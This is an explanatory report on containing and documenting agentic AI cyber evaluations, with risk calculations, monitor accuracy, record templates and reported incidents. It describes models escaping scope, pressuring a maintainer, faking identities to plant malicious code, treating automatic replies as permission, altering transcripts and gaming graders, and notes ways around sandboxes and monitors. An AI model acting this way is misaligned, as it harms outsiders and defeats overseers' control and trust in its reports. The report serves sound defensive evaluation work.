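These are mostly the organisations' own accounts, and an organisation can truthfully report that it has installed a monitor even if the monitor doesn't work well. To judge how well it works, outsiders would need to know how many attempts it misses and how much legitimate work it stops.

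### Forty offline challenges, widened three times

An invented example shows how the limits fit together. An evaluator has a harness for 40 capture-the-flag challenges. An agent attempts each challenge once, in a separate container without network access, for up to 100 steps. Her colleagues test the containers from inside and approve the setup. Over the next few months, the team adds a package mirror, raises the step limit to 5,000 and runs 200 attempts in parallel, five at each challenge.

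The mirror, a server with copies of public software packages, gives agents their first connection outside the container. If it fetches missing packages on request, it is also connected to the internet, and if agents can upload files, they can use it to store messages. The larger budget adds no access, but it lets an agent that has run out of ordinary ideas spend thousands of steps probing its surroundings. The parallel runs allow more attempts in the same time and produce far more activity than the staff can read.

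Suppose the mirror has a flaw that lets an agent reach the internet, and an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of finding and using it at each step. If agents use their full budgets and the steps are independent, the three changes combine as follows.

| Setup | Total steps | Chance that an agent gets out through the mirror |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,000 | 0 |
| Larger budget and 200 runs, but no mirror | 1,000,000 | 0 |
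| Mirror only | 4,000 | 0.4% |
| Mirror and 200 runs | 20,000 | 2% |
| Mirror and larger budget | 200,000 | 18% |
| All three | 1,000,000 | 63% |

A reviewer who examined only the mirror would have seen a risk of 0.4 per cent and might reasonably have accepted it. The budget and the extra runs then multiplied the number of steps by 250 without changing the mirror.

With all three changes, each run has about a 0.5 per cent chance of finding the flaw, so an average of one in 200 isolated runs would get out. If agents can write to the mirror, the first one out can leave instructions there for the other 199. The risk may also be higher because agents that have failed for a long time tend to try riskier methods, as OpenAI saw on ExploitGym.

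| Change | New risk by itself | New risk in combination | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | A connection outside the container and perhaps a place to write | A way out for long runs and a message board for parallel ones | A fixed set of packages on a read-only server with no internet connection, with a separate copy for each run |
| Budget 50 times larger | More time to probe the container | Enough time to find flaws in the mirror | Larger budgets released in steps, automatic stops for broken tasks, and permission to give up |
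| 200 parallel runs | More activity than people can read | Shared discoveries and pooled budgets | Separate logins, storage and networks, automatic monitoring, and one switch for all the runs |

The larger test also needs a much more accurate monitor. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 10,000 and ends the run each time. The chance that a run ends by mistake is 1 per cent over the original test's 100 steps but 39 per cent over 5,000 steps, so the evaluator would badly underestimate what the agent can do on long tasks. Bringing the chance back to 1 per cent would require a monitor that wrongly flags only about one harmless action in 500,000. An easier solution is to pause the run while a person checks the warning.

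The speed of a shutdown also matters more. If 200 agents each act once a minute, they take 12,000 actions in the hour AISI needed to stop its runs, and 66,000 in the five and a half hours before OpenAI began to stop the ExploitGym runs. A monitor that blocks actions before the harness carries them out avoids this delay, but only for behaviour it detects.

### When a change needs fresh approval

The example suggests deciding which changes need review by their effect on risk, which depends on *p*, the chance per step of a harmful action outside the scope, and *N*, the total number of steps in all runs. The network and tools determine whether a route out exists, and therefore whether *p* can be above zero. The model's skill and behaviour affect how large *p* is. The budget and the number of runs determine *N*.

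Any new network route, login, tool or shared service needs fresh approval, however minor it seems, because tests of the old setup couldn't have covered it. For the same reason, evaluators should reconsider the setup when they remove a filter, a monitor or a barrier between runs.

A new model also changes *p*, even if nothing else does. The new model should repeat the test from inside the sandbox before the evaluation begins. The setup needs full approval again if the model is better at cyber tasks than any model the reviewers considered, or if it tries something in the sandbox that earlier models didn't. This rule would have required AISI to reconsider its open network when Mythos 5 arrived.

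An approval can limit a budget by capping the steps per run and in total. Small increases then need no review until they reach a cap, and they can't add up to a large one unnoticed. If the reviewers of the 40 challenges had approved 10,000 steps in total, the team could have run each challenge twice, but would have needed another review for either the larger budget or the 200 runs.

Approval takes time, and Irregular often has only two or three days for a set of evaluations, which leaves little time for a committee to meet. An automatic test from inside the setup could run before every evaluation, with people reviewing only changes that cross one of these thresholds. The test is necessary even when nobody has changed anything, because people can't review a connection they don't know about. The people who want the larger evaluation shouldn't be the only ones to judge whether a change is minor.

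### What tight limits cost

Limits take away resources that a real attacker would have. An attacker can look up a newly published flaw, download an unfamiliar tool or rent a server. AISI opened its network in July so that its results would reflect this. A model may therefore be much more capable than its score in a sealed test indicates. A developer that trusts the score may release a dangerous model with weak safeguards, which could harm far more people than an accident during a test.

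AISI had already moved from public capture-the-flag challenges to custom networks for similar reasons. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the challenges were too simple, lacked realism and poorly represented the monitoring that defenders use.

Open tests have also revealed behaviour that earlier tests missed. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits did not indicate misalignment as severe as that in its incidents. AISI had never before seen an agent try to deceive real people. Sealing AISI's ranges in July would have prevented Mythos 5 from pressuring a software maintainer, but AISI would not have learned that the model would do so.

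This argument leaves out the maintainer, who never agreed to take part. *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that some critics thought it obvious that AISI should have kept its models off the open internet, particularly after the attack on Hugging Face. The case for open tests therefore depends on whether evaluators can get the same information without putting strangers at risk.

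An evaluator can widen a test in stages, first running it sealed, then adding a larger library of tools, then opening a few websites, and continuing only if each stage raises the score enough to justify the next. On Zero Energy, the sealed stage was enough for the strongest models. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Internet access couldn't have raised the two perfect scores, though it might have helped Sol.

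Help Net Security reports that, besides using known techniques, the agents devised new ones and built or repaired their own tools, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. But the router fault gave them a head start, and no human defenders were watching the network, so the scores don't show how the models would do against a well-guarded company. A sealed test can evidently detect a great deal of skill, but its unrealistic conditions can make the task too easy as well as too hard.

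Good behaviour at one stage is weak evidence of good behaviour at the next. If 40 runs contain no out-of-scope action, the true rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand at the same confidence would take about 3,000 runs with no such action. A model that behaves well when it has nobody to contact may also behave differently once it can reach people.

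Allow-lists would have prevented some of the July actions better than others. According to OpenAI, Sol registered accounts with outside tunnelling services, which can make a private machine reachable from the internet. A list of approved download sites would have blocked those services, but not the attack on the software project if the list included GitHub, where programmers both download tools and submit code to one another. Evaluators would have to restrict actions as well as addresses, for example with a gateway that fetches files from approved projects but refuses logins and uploads. This would still leave a small gap, because an agent can hide information in the name of a file it requests.

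### A simulated internet for GPT-6 Astra

In September, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with imitation internet services and developers, where the model could attempt a supply-chain attack without affecting real people. In this kind of attack, an attacker puts malicious code into software that other people install. AISI switched off the model's cyber filters. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that after AISI supplied a summary of earlier failed attempts, the model proposed attacking targets outside the test.

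GPT-6 Astra created fake identities, submitted harmless contributions to gain trust and praised its own work from other accounts until the simulated reviewer accepted its malicious code. It completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

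AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. So a clear prompt is not enough to contain this model, even if it makes attacks less common.

Astra also often asked for permission before attacking. The harness automatically replied that it should use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had reasoned that the reply was probably automatic. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Such requests give evaluators a chance to stop the agent before it does any harm, and a vague automatic reply wastes that chance. Evaluators can instead have the harness refuse anything outside the scope, or pause the run until a person answers.

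OpenAI's tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's figures: Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that the models' awareness of being tested limits what its alignment results can show.

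Both sets of results could be right, because the tasks differed and completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness. If each model attempted an attack in 40 per cent of runs, AISI's figures would mean that Astra succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts and Sol in 16 per cent. Greater skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often. A model that stayed within scope on a developer's tests may behave differently on a harder task, so evaluators shouldn't treat those tests as a reason to open a network.

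The simulation let AISI measure dangerous behaviour without putting any outsider at risk, which weakens the claim that only an open network can reveal such behaviour. But the percentages may not apply outside the simulation, because a model that detects it is in one may act differently. It might behave better in response to signs that it is being judged, or worse in response to signs that nobody can be hurt.

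AISI also knew what to look for, because it designed the test using information from earlier incidents, one of which had involved real people. The institute believes it can greatly expand this method to test for related failures, but says that how to detect failures no earlier model has shown is an urgent and open question. A simulation can include only the websites, people and weaknesses its builders have thought of, and an agent on the real internet may find others.

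## Recording what a setup permitted (2025 and 2026)

GPT-6 Astra's score of 29.2 per cent in AISI's supply-chain test came from a setup with a simulated internet, no cyber filters, and a harness that automatically answered requests for permission. Readers need to know these conditions to interpret the score, so evaluators need to publish a record of the setup with it. Including what the agent could reach also helps anyone who reuses the setup notice when it has been widened.

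### What a reader needs to know

A record should begin with the claim that the test was meant to support. OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim: that a model can do something when evaluators draw out its best performance, that safeguards withstand a certain kind of attack, and that one model outperforms another under equal conditions. Evidence for one kind of claim may not support another. If evaluators switch off the filters and allow a large budget, they learn about the model's ability but not about the filters. If they run two models, each in a harness tuned to it, they are comparing complete systems, and OpenAI recommends labelling the result that way.

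The record has to describe the model and its settings, the harness, the tools, the network rules, the safeguards in force and the budget in enough detail for somebody else to rebuild the setup. A harness can change every week under the same name, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping the code's commit hash, a string of characters that identifies one exact saved version. It also recommends recording which settings evaluators tried and discarded, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether they chose a harness in advance or tried ten and picked the one with the most favorable results.

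The International Network also suggests numbering the versions of an evaluation. The first number changes with a significant redesign, the second with an addition or adjustment, and the third with a bug fix. This numbering works for scores but could hide a change in access. An evaluator who opens network access so that packages install properly may consider that a bug fix and only change the version from 1.0.0 to 1.0.1. The record therefore needs a separate entry for every change in what the agent can reach since the last full review.

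Finally, the record should describe how evaluators looked for invalid successes. Hamin and Edelman divide these into solution contamination, where the agent finds information that improperly reveals the answer, and grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring. To detect contamination, evaluators can search the agent's commands and network logs for sources that might contain the answer. To detect grader gaming, they have to compare what the scoring program accepted with what the task was meant to measure. The record should also include how many successes they examined, how many they rejected, and how the rejections changed the score.

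Benchmark builders could do some of this work once for all evaluators. Hamin and Edelman suggest standardising what agents may and may not use on each benchmark, so that they all start from the same intended scope.

### OpenAI's playbook and the Harness Card

OpenAI published its playbook for outside evaluators in May 2026. Zhang and colleagues propose that every agent benchmark score come with a Harness Card, a form covering seven layers of the harness: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance.

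| Item | OpenAI's playbook | Harness Card |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | Yes | No |
| Model and reasoning setting | Yes | No |
| Harness | Choices that shaped the result | Detailed fields for each layer |
| Tools | Tool access | List of tools, their descriptions and error messages |
| Network and file access | Not listed | Yes |
| Permissions, secrets and human approval | Not listed | Yes |
| Developer's safeguards | Yes | Not listed |
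| Budget | Turns, tokens, attempts, time, cost and cost per success | Time limits and maximum steps |
| Changes between tests | Yes | Visible only by comparing two cards |
| Invalid successes | Checks made and their effect on the score | Whether others can audit failures, but no check for reward hacking |

OpenAI wrote for people who have to judge a safety claim, so its list is strongest on claims, safeguards and validity. Zhang and colleagues want to separate the harness's contribution to a score from the model's. Their card covers more of what a setup permitted than OpenAI's list does, because network access and permissions are part of how a harness runs. OpenAI's list includes tool access but no network rules, so an evaluator could truthfully report "shell" for either a sealed container or one with an open internet connection.

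Zhang and colleagues include network access in their minimum disclosure, but neither their example card nor the longer specification for their own experiment states whether agents could use the internet. Internet access could have affected the scores, because the experiment used tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark on which CAISI and Liu and Han caught agents downloading published fixes.

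The experiment ran three models of similar ability in three harnesses on 100 tasks. A different model came first in each harness, but never by more than 2.5 points, which could be chance. All three scored 8.5 to 13 points higher in the most elaborate harness than in the simplest. The most elaborate harness also replaced permissive tool rules with rules based on an allow-list. Because the researchers changed the permissions together with the checking and recovery features, the scores don't show whether the tighter permissions helped, hurt or made no difference.

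The two lists would work well together, but neither includes evidence that the settings on paper were in force during the run.

### Which requirements bind, and on whom

Guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary, as are the recommendations from OpenAI and from Zhang and colleagues. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026, with comments open until March 31. No final version seems to have appeared by late November. The draft is meant mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI systems, and it covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results.

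The draft treats permitted scope mostly as an influence on scores. Princeton University researchers who commented on it quote its statement that it focuses on measuring capabilities. DCOD's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026) reports that evaluators should document settings such as reasoning effort, and gives 500,000 weighted tokens as an example of a fixed budget. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft treats internet access as an especially consequential choice. The International Network refers readers to the draft for advice on configuring sandboxes. An evaluator who followed the draft would therefore record part of the permitted scope, but not necessarily every login or shared service.

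NIST is still extending this guidance. On November 24, it opened comments on another draft, about tests of how much AI helps people carry out tasks (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.

In practices published in October, NIST and two other US agencies recommended defining the security boundaries and scope of actions for each agent, The Vanguard USA reports. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a control incident as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the limits its operator has set, explicitly or implicitly, on the task or to ensure human oversight.

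To apply this definition, an investigator has to know the intended scope. If nobody wrote it down before the run, the operator has to reconstruct it afterwards, and the operator has an interest in concluding that no incident occurred. These practices are also voluntary, although they include a reminder of any legal duty organisations already have to report cybersecurity incidents.

The European Union comes closest to a binding requirement. Its AI Act obliges providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, and the code of practice describes one way to comply. Companies that choose to sign the code commit to its terms. The International Network notes that Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result is sound within the test), external validity (it carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility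 (other people can obtain it again).

These criteria give signatories good reason to record network rules. A score that an agent earned by downloading the answers isn't internally valid, and nobody can reliably reproduce a test without knowing what the agent could reach. But the three criteria cover only the quality of the result, so an evaluator could fully document an open internet connection, reproduce the score, and still put outsiders at risk. The code's commitments also apply to the companies that provide models, so an outside evaluator such as Irregular would normally take on similar duties only through a contract with one of them.

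### A record for the 40 challenges

A record with three columns can separate what evaluators planned, what they configured and what happened. The first column comes from the plan, the second from the settings, and the third from tests inside the sandbox and logs of the run.

The invented example below continues the case of the 40 capture-the-flag challenges, with the package mirror, the larger budget and the 200 parallel runs.

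| Part | Intended | Configured | Verified or observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A lower bound on the share of challenges the model can solve | Submitting the hidden text earns full marks | All 200 attempts finished |
| Model | One version, at the highest reasoning effort | Version and effort fixed in the settings | The host's records show the same version throughout |
| Harness | The version from the last full review | Version 1.2.0, with its commit hash | The hash matches on every test machine |
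| Tools | A shell for attacking the practice system | A shell with every command available to the account | A test script could also leave programs running in the background |
| Network | The practice system and the package mirror only | The firewall allows only these two addresses | Other direct connections failed, but the mirror's log contains three downloads from the internet |
| Shared storage | None | Uploads to the mirror switched off | A test upload failed |
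| Logins | A separate login for each run | One login for all 200 runs | The mirror's log can't distinguish one run from another |
| Safeguards | Developer's filters off, evaluator's monitor on | Same as intended | The monitor caught nine of ten planted test actions |
| Budget | Up to 5,000 steps per attempt | A limit of 5,000 steps | The average attempt cost $80 |
| Changes since the last full review | The mirror, a larger budget and parallel runs | These three, plus the shared login | The mirror's internet connection is also new |
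| Invalid successes | None counted | Staff examine every success | Of 14 apparent successes, four used an answer left in a file |

The intended and configured columns differ in the row for logins, so a reviewer could have caught that mistake before the run. The same columns match in the network row, and the firewall worked as the evaluator had set it up. The mirror's internet connection appeared only in the mirror's own log.

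The row for tools shows a more ordinary problem, which is that a shell permits far more than the evaluator needs. She may reasonably accept this in a sealed container. The record at least shows her decision to the next team, which may want to use the same shell in a container with network access.

Each entry in the last column should include the date and method of the check. An evaluator who has checked nothing should write "not tested", because a reader could mistake an empty cell for a clean result.

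The same columns would have exposed the false statement in Anthropic's prompts that the models had no internet access.

| Internet access | Intended | Configured | Verified or observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the companies believed | None | None | Not tested |
| What a check would have found | None | An open connection, contrary to the prompt | A script inside the environment reaches a public website |

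The first row looks consistent, but nobody had confirmed it. If the person filling in the configured column had copied the sentence from the prompt, that column would have matched the intended one, and the entry "not tested" would have been the only warning. A prompt's statement about the network shows only what its writer believed, so it isn't evidence for any column except the intended one.

### What a success costs

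In the invented record, 200 attempts at $80 each cost $16,000. Ten of them were valid successes, so the success rate was 5 per cent and each success cost $1,600 on average.

The average cost of one success is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate, here $80 / 0.05 = $1,600, because an agent that succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt needs 1/*p* attempts on average. But to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, an attacker would have to pay for 59 attempts, or $4,720.

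Counting invalid successes makes an attack look cheaper than it is, because someone breaking into a real company wouldn't find an answer file left behind by the test's builders. If the evaluator had counted all 14 successes, the success rate would have been 7 per cent and the apparent cost about $1,140.

The average can also hide large differences between tasks. If all ten valid successes came from two challenges that the agent solved every time, each success would have cost $80, and the $15,200 spent on the other 38 challenges would have produced no valid successes. The record should therefore give results for each challenge. Even then, five failures at one challenge are weak evidence that it is expensive to solve. At 95 per cent confidence, the success rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, in which case each success would cost only about $180.

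The cost per solved task may rise or fall when a score improves. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 both solved more tasks in the most elaborate harness than in the simplest. Calculated from their figures, the cost per solved task fell by about 42 per cent for GPT-5.4 and rose by about 37 per cent for GLM-5.1.

### What a clean result rules out

AISI's comparison of two cyber ranges in July had 122 runs. Even if none had contained an out-of-scope action, the true rate could still have been as high as about 2.4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If each run independently has a probability *r* of containing such an action, the chance of seeing none in 122 runs is (1 − *r*)^122, which falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 2.4 per cent. At that rate, about 240 of 10,000 later runs would contain out-of-scope actions.

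Dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates the upper bound. The five models that stayed within scope in AISI's test had 44 runs between them, which gives an exact bound of 6.6 per cent if all five had the same underlying rate. The bound for any one model would be higher.

The calculation assumes that the runs were independent, which is doubtful when agents share a service or can find one another's notes. If the 122 runs were equivalent to ten independent groups, the upper bound for a group would be about 26 per cent. The record therefore needs to include shared services and logins as well as the number of runs.

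The calculation also assumes that evaluators would have noticed every out-of-scope action. If their monitor detects nine in ten, the bound for 122 clean runs rises from 2.4 to 2.7 per cent. If it detects half, the bound is nearly 5 per cent. The record of the 40 challenges therefore includes a test of the monitor with ten planted actions. Ten is too few to measure the monitor's accuracy precisely, but the test is much better evidence than an unsupported statement that monitoring was on.

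### Why a transcript isn't enough

An agent that controls the machine its commands run on may be able to change the output recorded in its transcript. METR and Redwood Research examined a set of transcripts and found that agents had altered parts of about 7 per cent of them. OpenAI has stated that its graders' and monitors' logs were unaffected.

Even an accurate transcript leaves things out. A program running in the background may open connections after the command that started it has finished. In the invented record, the mirror's downloads from the internet wouldn't necessarily appear in any agent's transcript. An agent may also take a shortcut without mentioning it in its written reasoning, as AISI found when it studied cheating.

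Evaluators therefore need records from systems the agent can't write to. A network gateway can log every outside connection, the model's host can record its version and the tokens used, and a scoring program can inspect the final state of the practice system directly. These systems should send their logs to separate storage during the run, so an agent that later breaks into a machine can't erase the record of its earlier actions. The logs also have to show which run each entry came from, which the shared login in the invented record made impossible.

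In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga recommends checking an agent's account of its actions against the logs of the systems it acted on. This is sound advice for evaluators too, although a security vendor has a commercial interest in giving it. But those systems may belong to someone else, who may not know that anything happened.

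The article also describes delays that show why evaluators may need to keep their logs for months. Anthropic took 72 days to discover a false tip that one of its models had sent to Philadelphia police. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. An organisation that deleted logs after 60 days would have lost much of the evidence in all three cases.

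Transcripts are still necessary, because a network log can show that an agent contacted a website but not why. Evaluators learn the most by comparing the two. If the gateway recorded 43 connections and the transcript accounts for 40, someone should find out what caused the other three. They may have come from an automatic software update or from a program the agent left running.

There is no settled standard yet for which logs to keep. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI systems. NIST could then update its log-management guide to cover where models and data come from and what evidence is needed to investigate an incident.

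### Costs of disclosure

A full record of a dangerous-capability test could help an attacker, because it may contain the prompt, harness and budget that produced the most successful attack, as well as the monitor's weaknesses. OpenAI allows exceptions to its reporting list for security and confidentiality. These exceptions are reasonable, but they could also become an excuse for withholding embarrassing information.

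The International Network suggests keeping some test tasks and answers private, because later models may learn published ones in training or find them online. Zhang and colleagues point out that vendors also have little commercial incentive to describe the software around the model, because they compete on it.

Most information about permitted scope is less sensitive than the attack methods. An attacker would learn almost nothing useful from "No internet access, confirmed by a test from every container", the number of runs or the cost per success. The same is true of a disagreement between two entries in the record, once the evaluator has fixed the problem. Evaluators could publish these details and give the full record to the developer, an independent auditor or a government institute.

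They could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full record, a short string computed from its contents. An auditor who later receives the record can recompute the hash to check that nobody has changed the record since publication. This would stop an organisation from quietly rewriting the intended scope after an incident. It wouldn't prove that the original entries were true, so the auditor would still need the logs.

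Keeping these records still takes effort, and the amount varies greatly between entries. Testing software can save the model version, settings, commit hash and budget automatically, and a script can check the network before each run. Reading transcripts takes far longer. The International Network leaves open what evaluators with few resources should do first.

Testing several harnesses to learn how much each contributes to a score can also be expensive. Zhang and colleagues spent about $216 comparing three models in three harnesses. At $80 per attempt, one round of the same design, with 900 attempts, would cost $72,000. Evaluators could therefore reasonably be expected to run such a comparison for short programming tasks, but many small evaluators couldn't afford one for long cyber tasks. They could still afford the automatic entries and the network check, and could label everything else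 "not tested".
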